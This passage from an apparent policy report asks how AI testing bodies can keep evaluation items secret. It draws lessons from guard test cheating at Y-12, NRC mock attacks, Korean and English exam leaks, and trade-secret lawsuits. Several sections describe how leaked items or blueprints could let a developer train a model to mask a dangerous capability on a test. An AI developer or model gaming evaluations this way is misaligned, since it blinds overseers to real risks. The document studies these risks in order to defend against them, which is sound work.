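The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been passing on secret details of tests since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would target and whether they would create a diversion. About three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, managers reportedly told the guards the target, the exact number of attackers and where the diversion would be.

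Guards also described cheating that didn't require a leak. Some had put the batteries in their sensors backwards or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, so that simulated shots didn't register. Managers had replaced weaker guards with better ones for the day and kept extra armed guards on standby.

The inspector general found this testimony "credible and compelling" but had no documents to support or refute it. Two Wackenhut employees whom guards had identified denied leaking anything. They said the company concentrated its training on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted. A guard who didn't know this, they said, might wrongly assume the plan had leaked. That could explain why guards had practised defending the right building, but not how they knew the exact number of attackers. An AI developer accused of using a leaked test blueprint could offer a similar explanation,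 which would often be true.

Wackenhut did acknowledge the use of standby guards. It said it had since introduced a "snapshot" procedure, which records where guards are at a given moment and starts the exercise from those positions.

Wackenhut only took over security at Oak Ridge in January 2000. If the older accounts are accurate, guards cheated under several contractors, which suggests that the cheating was due more to the arrangement than to the company. Under that arrangement, Wackenhut's staff helped plan the tests in detail and then defended the site in them. The inspector general recommended that the department reconsider this and add "firewalls" between the two jobs.

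### Why clearance didn't help

Armed guards at a nuclear weapons plant normally need a security clearance, though the inspector general's report doesn't discuss clearances. Vetting people for disloyalty does little to prevent this kind of leak, because a supervisor who shows a test scenario to a cleared colleague on the same side is unlikely to think of it as betrayal. Ronald Timm, a consultant who had analysed security at the department's plants, told the Associated Press that most security forces "don't like to lose".

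Nothing suggests that the scenarios reached anyone outside the site, and security clearance may well have helped to prevent that. But clearance did not remove the motive to help an employer pass. Someone who leaves work on the classified US benchmark to join an AI developer acquires that motive once they start the new job, however carefully the government vetted them.

### Mock attackers at civilian nuclear plants

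The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power plants, also tests guards with mock attacks. Before September 2001, the attackers were often guards from the plant under test or from other plants. In trials in 2003, the NRC found that such attackers didn't always attack well, and it wanted a properly trained team by October 2004. Hiring the 40 people needed for its own team would have taken too long, so it let the industry supply one.

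In June 2004 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the contract to Wackenhut, which already guarded about half the country's nuclear plants. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2006) reports that NRC staff immediately wondered whether Wackenhut would attack its competitors' sites more aggressively than its own.

In June 2003, the same month as the Y-12 test, the Energy Department had offered to provide the NRC with attackers, but the NRC's staff left the offer out of the paper that set out the commissioners' choices. The department would probably have used Wackenhut Services, a subsidiary that guarded no power plants but did guard Y-12. When so few companies have the necessary skills, a regulator may not be able to find one without a conflict of interest.

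The industry made three promises to keep the attackers separate from the guards, which the NRC (2004) set out in a letter to the Project On Government Oversight:

- The manager of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive.
- The team would include guards from all plants, including those that Wackenhut's competitors protected.
- Nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked.

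The institute could check team lists to see whether Wackenhut kept its promises about membership, but it had to take the chief executive's word that the team's manager answered to nobody else. All three promises were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them.

The NRC relied more on controlling the exercises itself. It chose the targets, approved the attack plans, sent contractors to follow the attackers and judged the result. Its inspectors also knew how long a guard should take to move between posts, so a guard who arrived too early would stand out. This is a good check on defenders who know about the attack in advance, but it is less useful against an attacker who holds back slightly.

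### How outside reviewers judged the separation

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was sceptical at first. Wells (2004), in *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, told Congress that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence, and cited the cheating allegations at Oak Ridge. A law passed in 2005, now in the U.S. Code (2014), requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence these exercises, but lets the agency decide what is necessary.

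After watching three inspections, the GAO reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that the programme had improved significantly, but that the NRC needed to protect its scenarios better. During a safety check before one exercise, a plant employee made gestures that may have shown guards which targets the attackers would go for. In another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position. Many people also had access to the scenarios after signing a nondisclosure form, and the GAO thought each additional person increased the risk of a leak. Even a perfect separation inside Wackenhut would not have prevented these lapses, because they had little to do with who employed the attackers.

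The NRC's inspector general concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between Wackenhut's attackers and its guards. But the inspector general thought the NRC's inspectors would probably notice if someone had leaked a scenario, and found no sign of a leak when observing exercises at three plants.

The overlap continued with G4S, Wackenhut's parent company, which managed the attack team and also guarded a number of plants, according to an undated NRC fact sheet. Two plant owners, NextEra and Entergy, later developed their own joint attack team, according to an NRC staff paper.

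### Trusted agents and the test schedule

The NRC asked people who needed advance knowledge of an exercise to become "trusted agents". They signed an agreement not to discuss the plan with anyone except other trusted agents, and to help keep the exercise realistic and safe. The NRC's inspectors and a representative of the plant decided who at the plant needed to know, and kept the number as low as they could.

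An agreement like this is more specific than a clearance or a general NDA because it identifies a particular test and the people the signer may discuss it with. The NRC weakened it by exempting the attackers on the grounds that they already had clearances. Their manager at Wackenhut made them sign anyway, but received the schedule of upcoming tests without first signing the equivalent agreement.

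That schedule caused a problem much like the one AI testing bodies have. The NRC told its contractors which plants it would test over the next three years, and told the institute which it would test in the first six months, long before they needed to know. People who had the schedule then changed jobs. The institute's project manager left, and the successor went on to work for a plant operator. Wackenhut's attack team manager moved to another post in the company. The NRC Office of the Inspector General was also told that an employee on loan to the institute from a plant operator may have passed on the date of a test at one of that operator's plants.

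The NRC had already begun sending the institute the schedule three months at a time. Like a cooling-off period, this means less of the information is still useful when someone leaves, but it doesn't restrict anyone's career. An AI testing body could likewise wait until shortly before a test to tell most of its staff which model and items it will use.

### The second leak at Y-12

Trusted agents did not prevent another leak at Y-12. After intruders got into the site in July 2012, the Energy Department sent inspectors to assess its security, partly with a written test of what the guards knew. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him.

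The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how the test reached the guards. The inspectors' office had emailed the test and its answers, encrypted, to trusted agents, including one at B&W, the company that ran Y-12, and asked whether the questions suited the site. The B&W official forwarded the test to a manager at the guard company, by then called WSI-Oak Ridge, who was not a trusted agent. The manager sent it to two officers. One of them commented on the questions, mentioned them at a daily meeting and emailed them to the shift captains as a study aid. The test then spread to lieutenants and ordinary guards.

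The guard company's staff said they hadn't intended to cheat and hadn't noticed the document was labelled as a test. The inspector general doubted this. The officer's email warned that it would "not be a good idea" for guards to have the questions in hand during an audit. A copy the company later supplied left out the words about the audit. The officer said he had printed an edited draft by mistake, and the company fired him. The inspector general could not establish whether the omission was a cover-up.

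Encryption protected the test only until the first recipient opened it. The email didn't include instructions for trusted agents on handling the test, and the department's written rules mentioned trusted agents only for practical exercises such as mock attacks. The B&W official said he thought those rules didn't apply to written tests, and that he had handled questions the same way at another site.

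The department had consulted the contractor because many of its own officials didn't know enough about guard work to check the questions. The federal security official at Y-12 had also received the test but didn't think it was his job to comment. A testing body without enough technical staff could similarly end up asking a developer's engineers whether a task works properly, which would reveal the task to them.

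The inspectors rewrote the test before giving it to the guards. Their office also revised its trusted agent agreement, but the new version didn't specifically mention written tests, which the office promised to correct. The office began using emails that recipients had to acknowledge and could not forward, and in at least one later case it had people check the questions in person instead. The inspector general wanted federal officials to do more of the checking, so that contractors would rarely see tests of their own work in advance.

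## School examination authors in South Korea and England

Exam boards have a problem much like the Energy Department's at Y-12, because many of the people who know enough to write a test also work for those who will take it. In South Korea, some teachers who worked on the national university entrance exam also sold practice questions to private academies. In England, some teachers write exams that their own pupils sit. South Korea isolates its authors until the exam is over, while England lets its authors keep teaching but tries to limit what they know about the next paper.

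### Forty days without a phone

The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE) produces South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test, or Suneung, which takes place every November and strongly influences which university a student can attend. According to The Korea Herald's *Suneung exam writers to be released after 40 days of isolation* (2026), about 500 writers and reviewers and some 280 administrative staff moved to an undisclosed site in October to prepare the exam of November 19, 2026. They couldn't leave or use smartphones, tablets or Bluetooth earphones, and could go online only to look up reference material for the questions. They were due to go home once the exam ended at 5:45 p.m.

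Unlike an NDA, isolation doesn't depend much on the authors' honesty. Someone who wants to sell a question, or who might reveal one by accident, can't tell anyone outside. By the time the authors get out, all the candidates have seen the questions, so the authors can no longer leak anything from that paper.

An AI testing body could rarely copy this. Keeping 780 people on site for 40 days takes 31,200 person-days, and AISI has only about 100 employees. Testing bodies also reuse their items, which is a bigger obstacle. A body that wanted to give the same items to next year's models would have to isolate the writers until then. Isolation could still work for a single important test, though it would be expensive and unpopular. Ten people could write fresh items after the developer had handed over the final version of its model, then stay offline for the week it took the model to finish the test.

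### What the authors sold before and after

Korean academies constantly need realistic practice questions, and schoolteachers are an obvious source. In August 2023, 297 teachers reported their own paid work for academies when the education ministry invited them to do so. Daum's *Teachers earned illicit millions by colluding with cram schools* reports that they described 768 cases, 537 of which involved writing mock exam questions.

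Most of this work needn't have involved any secret, because a teacher can write a good practice question without ever having seen an official paper in preparation. But The Korea Times' *In Korea, 24 teachers caught illegally selling exam questions to private educators* (2023) reported that the ministry had also identified 24 teachers who sold questions to academies before or after working on the Suneung or its official mock exams. The ministry accused four of them of hiding earlier sales when they became exam authors.

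South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection reported in February 2025 that private education companies had paid 249 teachers 21.29 billion won (about $14 million at recent exchange rates) for supplying questions between 2018 and June 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Two Gwangju Teachers Caught Selling College Entrance Exam Questions*. The teachers received an average of about 85 million won ($56,000) each. Companies in Seoul and the surrounding province of Gyeonggi paid 93% of the money.

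Some of the sellers ran businesses. One teacher formed a team of 36 serving teachers for a company that the teacher's spouse had set up in 2019, and the company sold questions for nearly 1.9 billion won in four years. Another had written textbooks for EBS, the public educational broadcaster, whose books are officially linked to the Suneung. Asia Business Daily reports that this teacher sold one tutor 8,000 questions for 580 million won, or about $48 each. The audit board also found that teachers who had reviewed the Suneung and its mock exams had formed a group to supply questions to academies.

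Police figures suggest that better questions cost more. Asia Business Daily's *Formation of Question Production Teams and Systematic Sales* gives a price of 100,000 to 500,000 won ($66 to $330) for a single Suneung practice question. AI developers generally pay more than that for training tasks, so people who write AI tests have at least as much reason to take a second job.

Isolation did little about any of this. Authors spend about 40 days learning which questions KICE accepts, which ones reviewers reject, and how hard a question can be. They leave with that knowledge, and next year's standards will probably be much the same. An author can write for an academy until the day before going in and, because the rule ends with the exam, can do so again the following week. One of fourteen teachers whom police investigated for selling questions between April 2019 and November 2023 reviewed an official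 mock exam in about May 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Private Education Cartel' 46 Active Teachers Indicted...Including CSAT Question Committee Members*.

### The passage in question 23

Question 23 of the English paper in November 2022 used an extract from *Too Much Information*, a book by a Harvard law professor that had no Korean edition. The same passage had appeared in a practice-test booklet by the well-known tutor Jo Jung-sik. Herald Business reports that the booklet came out two months before the exam and that the match led to allegations that Jo had obtained exam questions in advance. Daum's *A dirty cartel of collusion in education*, a newspaper editorial, treats the question as the clearest example of collusion between teachers and academies.

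A coincidence is hard to believe, but the dates also count against a leak from the isolation site. If the authors entered the site about 40 days before the exam, as they did in 2026, Jo's booklet was already in print. More likely, somebody involved in the exam had already seen the passage in material that also reached Jo or one of his suppliers. Isolation can't stop authors from using material they saw before they arrived.

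KICE could have caught this by comparing its draft questions with the practice booklets already on sale. An AI testing body can search for its draft items on the public internet, but it can't easily search the private training tasks that data companies sell to developers. It could ask those companies to run the comparison on an isolated computer, or at least ask its own writers whether they have used an idea before.

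### The trials of the tutors

On December 30, 2025, prosecutors charged two large academies and 46 people, including Jo, another star tutor called Hyun Woo-jin, and serving and former teachers (Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict 'Star Instructors' Hyun Woojin and Jo Jungshik Without Detention*). According to the indictment, one of the academies, Sidae Injae, paid teachers over 700 million won, and the other, Gangnam Daesung, paid over 1.1 billion won (Asia Business Daily's *Hyun Woojin and Jo Jungshik Paid Up to 180 Million Won*).

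The main charge falls under South Korea's anti-graft law, which police first applied in 2024 to teachers who sold exam questions. The law bans officials, including teachers, from accepting more than 1 million won at a time, or 3 million won a year, from the same person, even if the money has nothing to do with their work. It exempts payments due under a legitimate private transaction, and the trials have depended largely on whether that exemption applies.

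Prosecutors said that Hyun and an employee of a textbook company paid two mathematics teachers 346 million won between March 2020 and May 2023, and sent another 75 million won in the name of a third teacher's spouse. In July 2026 they asked for a year in prison for each of the four defendants. *"공교육 신뢰 훼손" vs "정당한 문항 거래"…'스타강사' 현우진, 징역 1년 구형* (박, 2026) reports their argument that the trade damaged trust in public education. The prosecutors added that teachers who sell questions also set exams at their own schools, so pupils at the academy may see those questions first. Hyun's lawyer replied that Hyun needed questions for a textbook and paid for them under contract.

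The judge acquitted all four on August 26. Hyun had also bought questions from specialist companies at similar prices, so the judge concluded that the teachers had received a fair price rather than a disguised bribe. Financial News' *Woojin Hyun Acquitted at First Trial in CSAT Question Trading Case* (2026) quotes the ruling's description of criminal punishment as "the last resort for resolving problems". Prosecutors had also said that the teachers broke the rules on second jobs, but the judge held that this made no difference under the anti-graft law.

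Comparing prices is a sensible way to look for bribes, but it can't show whether a seller used inside knowledge. According to Korean Law Demystified's *Korea's Top Math Tutor Acquitted* (2026), prosecutors alleged that Hyun wanted teachers with experience of EBS textbooks and entrance exam material. If other buyers want the same people, the market price includes a premium for what those people know. A developer that paid a government test writer the usual rate for training tasks would easily pass the judge's price comparison. To prevent this, a testing body needs a contract that restricts such work, whatever it pays.

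Jo is still on trial, accused of paying teachers about 80 million won and of having a teacher obtain EBS textbook files before publication. According to the Korean news site NewsTomato, the judge, like the one in Hyun's case, has said the central issue is how far the exception for private transactions extends. At the first full hearing, on October 16, 2026, Jo denied all the charges and called the sales legitimate private dealings, the news agency Newspim reported. Hyun's acquittal may help Jo with the charge about the payments, but it doesn't settle the one about the files, because paying a fair price for a teacher's own questions is no defence to taking someone else's unpublished book. None of the reported charges involves obtaining the Suneung paper itself.

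Employers can act more easily than prosecutors, because a school can punish a teacher for an unauthorised second job without proving that the money was a bribe or that any question was secret. According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry issued guidelines in December 2023 on which outside jobs teachers may get permission to hold, and said it would press education offices to discipline teachers who had traded questions.

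### Eton, Winchester and the Ofqual review

England also had a scandal in the summer of 2017, though it involved much smaller sums and no academies. A deputy head at Eton College resigned over allegations that he had circulated questions from a forthcoming economics exam to colleagues. He was also a principal examiner for the board that set the exam. Soon afterwards, Winchester College suspended its head of history of art over allegations that he had given pupils information about questions in two papers. The exams were for the Pre-U, an alternative to A-levels, the usual school-leaving exams in England. Schools Week's *Ofqual to review rules on teachers setting exams amid Eton cheating scandal* describes both cases.

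Ofqual's *Teacher involvement in developing exam papers and other confidential assessments* (2017), an interim report by the exam regulator, reports that both teachers disclosed information to their students. These leaks required no recruitment, payment or change of job, because the two men already worked for the people who would benefit, and good grades reflect well on a teacher.

Ofqual could have barred teachers from writing exams in the subjects they teach. *Review of exam setting processes* (2017), which announced its review, had already said that involving teachers "has many benefits" and that malpractice by teachers was rare. The two known cases involve less than 0.2% of the roughly 1,300 teachers who help write exams in England, though nobody knows how many cases went undetected. One likely benefit is that someone who teaches 17-year-olds every day knows which wording will confuse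 them and how much they can write in an hour. In a small subject such as history of art, a ban would probably leave very few qualified authors. Testing bodies hire from AI developers, despite the conflict of interest, for much the same reason.

Ofqual's *Decisions on teacher involvement in the development of confidential assessment materials* (2018) kept teachers as authors but tightened the rules around them. Exam boards must now manage the specific risk that a teacher will disclose confidential material. They must also take account of guidance that lists possible safeguards, but they can choose those that suit each qualification. One safeguard is to keep authors from knowing whether or when their questions will be used. Ofqual thought this would make it possible to use teachers for "even the most high-stakes assessments".

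### Writing more questions than the exam needs

To keep authors in the dark, a board has to collect more questions than it needs and choose among them later. Suppose a bank holds 100 questions, one author wrote 10 of them, and the board draws 20 at random for the paper. The expected number of that author's questions on the paper is

20 × 10/100 = 2

There is about a 10% chance that none of the ten questions appears and an 11% chance that four or more do. If the author teaches pupils the answers to all ten, a pupil who would otherwise have scored 60% would score 64% on average, by the formula used earlier for AI models.

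An author who wrote 2 questions for a paper of 20, with no bank behind it, would also know a tenth of the paper. Surplus questions in a bank don't reduce that share, but they force the author to coach pupils on ten questions to benefit from two. Each wasted lesson takes time and gives somebody another chance to notice. The arrangement is a form of compartmentalization, since the author sees only part of the bank and doesn't see which questions are drawn.

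Keeping authors from knowing which of their items will be used, and when, protects AI tests less than school exams. A developer can train a model on ten leaked items almost as easily as on two. Hiding the date doesn't help much either, because a developer can keep a leaked item in its training data for every later model, while a teacher's pupils take the exam once and gain nothing from a question that comes up three years later. A testing body gets most of its protection from limiting each author's share of the item bank and from retiring old items. It still has to keep secret which items are drawn, even from staff who can see the whole bank.

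Some respondents to Ofqual's consultation doubted that boards could manage this safeguard. Ofqual answered that a board that couldn't build a bank of questions could prepare several complete papers instead. The two methods carry different risks. For example, an author who wrote 20 of the 100 questions might leak them all. If those 20 make up one of five complete papers, the leak has a one in five chance of giving away the whole exam and is otherwise worthless. If the board scatters them through the bank, about 4 will appear on the paper, and the chance that none will is under 1%.

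Which method is safer for a dangerous-capability test depends on how far the model is over the limit. If it is only slightly over, knowing a fifth of the items can be enough to hide this, so the testing body would do better to use complete papers, since the leaked paper usually won't be the one used. A model far over the limit can't pass by knowing a fifth of the items, but it would pass if the developer happened to have the right paper. A body that doesn't know in advance how far over the limit a model might be could keep several separate banks, with different authors for each, and draw at random from one of them.

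None of these methods protects the test blueprint. An author who has written ten questions has probably read the instructions to authors, seen sample questions and discussed how to mark the answers. An author who teaches can use all of that to prepare pupils for the other 18 questions. This does little harm to school exams, because boards publish the syllabus anyway. It could seriously harm an AI test with a secret blueprint, because a developer could train its model on imitations of the questions. A testing body could commission each author to write about a single topic and withhold the rest of the blueprint. Each author would then know more about that topic, but not about the whole test.

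### Checking results at the authors' schools

Ofqual also wanted boards to look for signs of cheating, for example by sampling the results of pupils whose teachers had helped to write the exam (Tes' *Check results of pupils taught by teacher-examiners for cheating, exam boards told*). Some respondents questioned whether statistics could reliably detect cheating, and Ofqual had published a literature review which concluded that such methods can't prove that anyone cheated. Ofqual kept the idea because it thought monitoring could still help to detect and deter malpractice, but told boards to consider whether a particular method would give reliable information.

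In the example above, the board would learn more from the author's own two questions than from the class average. Suppose the author teaches a class of 25 whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The class average will then vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, so a gain of 4 points wouldn't stand out. On the author's two questions, the class gives 50 answers, of which about 30 should be right. If all 50 are right, the board has good reason to look into it, although an innocent teacher may have taught those two topics well.

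An AI testing body has a harder job because it usually tests one model at a time, not a class of 25. A model with a true success rate of 60% will get both of the author's items right 36% of the time by luck. The body would learn more by running all ten, because the same model would get them all right only 0.6% of the time. With a closed model, though, that means sending eight more secret items to the developer's servers.

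Boards may also sample lesson plans and classroom tests to check whether an author has concentrated on topics in the upcoming exam. Respondents called this "unnecessarily draconian" and pointed out that a cheating teacher is unlikely to put the cheating in writing, according to Schools Week. Ofqual kept it as an option for some situations. The objection seems right about deliberate cheats, but a lesson plan could reveal a teacher who had unintentionally drifted towards the exam's topics. For someone who writes both AI tests and training tasks, the equivalent check would be to sample the training tasks. The testing body would rarely see them, because they belong to the data company or its customer.

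### Declared interests and named authors

Exam boards in England must keep an up-to-date register of their conflicts of interest. Most of those who commented to Ofqual on this rule indicated that it would change little, because boards already kept track. A register would change more in AI testing, where freelance writers may not know which developer is paying for their other work. It would also depend on truthful answers, and the Korean ministry's complaint against four authors shows how a declaration can fail. A testing body could ask at least those who will see many items for evidence of recent income from data companies as well as a signed declaration.

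Ofqual considered whether exam boards should have to publish their authors' names, and left the decision to the boards. Nearly everyone who disagreed wanted to forbid publication. Some boards name their chairs of examiners to reassure schools that experts are in charge, but generally keep other names private. AI researchers usually want public credit for a test they helped write, but a developer or data company could use a published list of authors to find people to recruit. A testing body could delay the credit until it has retired the items.

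Another idea from the review was an annual oath of confidentiality for teachers who write exams, according to Tes' *Watchdog says stronger safeguards needed to prevent teachers leaking exam papers* (2017). An oath wouldn't stop someone who had decided to cheat, but a testing body could use the occasion to discuss its freelance writers' other jobs with them and tell them which subjects to avoid.

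## Confidentiality agreements in court

A testing body can sue a former author who breaks an NDA, but it must first discover the leak and then prove it in court. No public ruling has yet dealt with leaked AI test items. The closest cases involve exam questions and trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. Most judges have wanted evidence that someone copied, disclosed or used a secret, but in one well-known case a US appeals court kept a man out of a new job because of what he knew.

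### The PepsiCo manager who knew the plans

William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California, which had annual revenue of more than $500 million, and knew the company's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. In late 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, whose Gatorade competed with PepsiCo's sports drink. Redmond had signed a confidentiality agreement but had never agreed not to compete. PepsiCo still won a court order that kept him out of the job for six months.

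In *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond*, Flaum (1995) explained that the appeals court upheld the order because Redmond could not help Quaker decide how to price and distribute its drinks without relying on what he knew about PepsiCo's plans. Quaker would gain enough from anticipating PepsiCo's moves that it would not need to copy anything. Flaum compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player joins the opposing team, playbook in hand, before a big game.

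Lawyers call this theory "inevitable disclosure". Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) points out that PepsiCo therefore did not have to prove that Redmond had actually misused a secret. But Flaum did not think taking a similar job at a competitor was enough by itself. Redmond had also misled PepsiCo about whether he had accepted Quaker's offer, which gave the judges less reason to trust his promise to keep quiet.

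This reasoning would suit a test blueprint, because an author can use one without repeating any of it. If an author knew the plan of a test due in March, a court that followed *PepsiCo* could keep them off a developer's training team until April. If the testing body planned to use the blueprint for five years, a ban that long would be harder to justify, since it could ruin the author's career.

### Why California rejects the theory

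Most large US developers are based in California, where an employer can't get an order like PepsiCo's. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most agreements that stop people from working in their profession. The main exception is for people who sell a business.

Fybel (2002) applied the same policy to inevitable disclosure in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company*. A sales executive had moved from one lock maker to another and, like Redmond, had signed a confidentiality agreement but no agreement not to compete. The court objected that inevitable disclosure would in effect add the missing agreement afterwards, without the employee's consent. California was in the minority at the time. According to FindLaw, the court found in its survey that most courts that had considered the theory had adopted some form of it, though a growing number were rejecting it.

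A later California case involved Hooked Media, a small company, and Apple, which had hired some of its engineers. The appeals court ruled that a company does not misappropriate a trade secret just by having knowledge of it (Mann-O'Halloran and Miller, *As A Reminder That California Has Rejected The Doctrine Of Inevitable Disclosure*). Similarly, under federal trade secret law, any conditions a judge puts on someone's new job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, "not merely on the information the person knows".

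These rules also restrict cooling-off periods. METR is based in Berkeley, so it can't write a one-year ban on joining Anthropic into its employment contracts. Congress could impose a ban by law, as it did for bank examiners. A developer could also decide on its own not to hire recent testers, but an agreement with the testing body not to hire them might break antitrust law.

AISI has more freedom to use non-compete agreements, because English courts will enforce one that goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. But since 2024, California has treated these agreements as void no matter where the employee signed them. A researcher who left AISI for a job in San Francisco could therefore face a dispute over which country's law applies.

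### Exam questions that doctors passed on

The American Board of Internal Medicine certifies doctors in the United States, partly through multiple-choice exams. Its lawsuits show how an exam owner can enforce secrecy against individuals. The lawsuits mainly involved test-takers, not the staff who wrote the exams, but the board had to prove much the same things an AI testing body would.

The board warns candidates that its questions are copyrighted, registers them with the US Copyright Office, and searches the internet for leaks. In one search it found sample questions on the website of Arora Board Review, a company that prepared doctors for the exams, and concluded that they came from the board's own questions. The board sued the company and obtained the owner's emails, which led it to individual doctors.

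One of them was Sarah Von Muller, who signed a "Pledge of Honesty" when she took the gastroenterology exam in November 2008. According to the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Von Muller* (2012), the board alleged that about a month earlier she had bought real exam questions from Arora for $480 and a promise to supply more after her exam.

The jury awarded the board $82,446 for copyright infringement and $8,668 for breach of contract, according to the legal database Midpage. The board claimed its legal fees exceeded $850,000 and asked the court to make Von Muller pay $371,049 of them. An appeals court later threw out the first fee award, and Joyner (2014) had to recalculate it in *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Von Muller*.

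The damages were about a ninth of what the board said it had spent on lawyers. For an AI testing body, replacing leaked items would usually be cheaper than suing. Barber and Denain heard ordinary prices of up to $2,000 for a training task, and at that price a body could replace 40 items for $80,000. It would have to replace them even if it sued and won, because a court can't make a developer's staff forget them. In a 1983 case about the US medical school admission test, summarised by the US Copyright Office, the court found that a preparation company's continued use of copied questions would make them worthless to their owner.

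### The exam the board could not produce

The board lost its longest case in January 2026. Before Jaime Salas Rushford took his own exam in August 2009, he emailed Arora several pages of handwritten notes. Geraldine Luna, a colleague who had taken the exam that day, testified that she had described her questions to him by phone and that the notes recorded the call. Salas Rushford denied that the notes came from her.

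The board did not sue Rushford until 2014. Copyright claims must normally begin within three years, but an appeals court let this one continue because the three years ran from when the board discovered the leak (Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case*). That rule would help an AI testing body, which might not notice an odd score until long after an author had left.

In *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Jaime Salas Rushford* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the board still lost because it did not show that the 46 questions it claimed Rushford had copied could have been on Luna's exam. It did not produce her exam or explain how it chose questions for each candidate. The 2009 question bank appeared to contain thousands of questions, and each candidate saw at most a few hundred. The board's expert had matched the notes to particular questions, but the court did not accept the similarity as proof that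 Luna had seen them.

A simple record of which questions Luna saw could have filled the gap. If her exam had 240 questions drawn at random from a bank of 4,000, it would have contained about three of the 46 on average, with a 94% chance of at least one. With those figures the board could have shown that some overlap was likely, but it would have needed the exam itself to show which questions she saw. An AI testing body should keep a dated record of every item each author opens, and retain it for years after the author leaves.

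The board also could not get statutory damages, which US copyright law offers without proof of actual loss, because it registered its 2009 questions in September, a month after the emails. A testing body that wants those damages has to register its items before anyone leaks them.

Copyright would give AI tests only limited protection. One of the three judges, Patty Shwartz, thought there was enough evidence that Luna had seen the questions, but would still have ruled for Rushford. Copyright protects the wording of a question, not the medical knowledge it tests, and rough notes were too different from a multiple-choice question. An author who describes the trick in an AI task without copying its text would have a similar defence. US copyright also doesn't cover anything that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so the US centre has no copyright in test items its own staff wrote.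 Items that Scale's chemists wrote for DualChem could qualify for copyright.

Montgomery-Reeves cites a case with better evidence. Employees of a bar exam preparation company regularly took the exam, wrote down the questions and carried the notes out. One admitted using the notes to write practice questions. An author who moves to a company that sells training tasks could do the same from memory, and there might be no notes to find.

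### xAI and the engineer with its files

Courts can act quickly when a leak involves files. In 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers. The complaint alleged that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on July 25, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI said that he had renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and that he had admitted this in a handwritten document with his lawyer present. Li has since denied wrongdoing.

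xAI's confidentiality agreement was very broad. It covered "know-how" and any non-public information that a competitor could use against the company. It also required leavers to return documents, delete copies from personal devices and let xAI check that they had done so. Li signed a certificate on his last day confirming that he had complied.

xAI sued on August 28, and Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order five days later. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that specialists could find and remove xAI's material. It also barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that everything was gone.

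The restriction on Li had much the same effect as the order against Redmond, although California rejects inevitable disclosure. But it was based on xAI's evidence of copied files, and it was due to end once those files had been deleted. A judge could not set an equivalent condition for a former test author who took no files, because nobody can confirm that a person has forgotten a test.

Li also faced a criminal investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that his lawyer feared parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself. Lin let Li specify which parts he refused to obey for that reason, and asked both sides to argue the point. Similarly, if a testing body reports a suspected leak to the police, the suspect may become less willing to tell it what has leaked.

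### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives had left within a few months, nearly all of them for OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI had organised the departures to get its secrets. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again.

According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), Lin accepted that several employees had taken confidential information, and that two of them had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the same time. But she wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the theft or that the new employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. The evidence about the others was even weaker, since one had tried and failed to open an xAI document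 after joining OpenAI and two were not accused of taking anything.

The order against Li also made xAI's case against OpenAI harder. OpenAI withdrew his job offer after the order, so he never worked there and xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used his files. Tishler (2026) warns other companies about this effect in *XAI V. OpenAI*. An AI testing body should still ask for a quick order, since it gains more from keeping a test item out of a model than from winning damages later.

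xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). Its amended complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI had wanted to learn about its training methods, which Li understood well.

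Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15, 2026. Stempel (2026) reports in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* that she considered it routine to ask job candidates about their past work, and said a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked. She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. xAI's separate case against Li was still pending then.

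Lin's concern about job interviews is reasonable, but a leak could also easily begin in one. Suppose a developer asks a former AISI employee to present their best work, which is a set of secret cyber tasks. Under Lin's reasoning, the request alone would not make the developer liable, and the candidate would have to decide on the spot how much to leave out.

### Proving that a developer used a secret

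Tishler writes that xAI's case might have been saved by evidence that a recruiter told candidates to bring confidential material, or that OpenAI made a job conditional on it. Otherwise, xAI needed signs that OpenAI's products contained xAI's secrets. Such signs are hard to find with AI because an outsider can't see which code or methods went into a model. A company can normally demand the other side's internal documents only after its case has survived a motion to dismiss, and xAI's did not.

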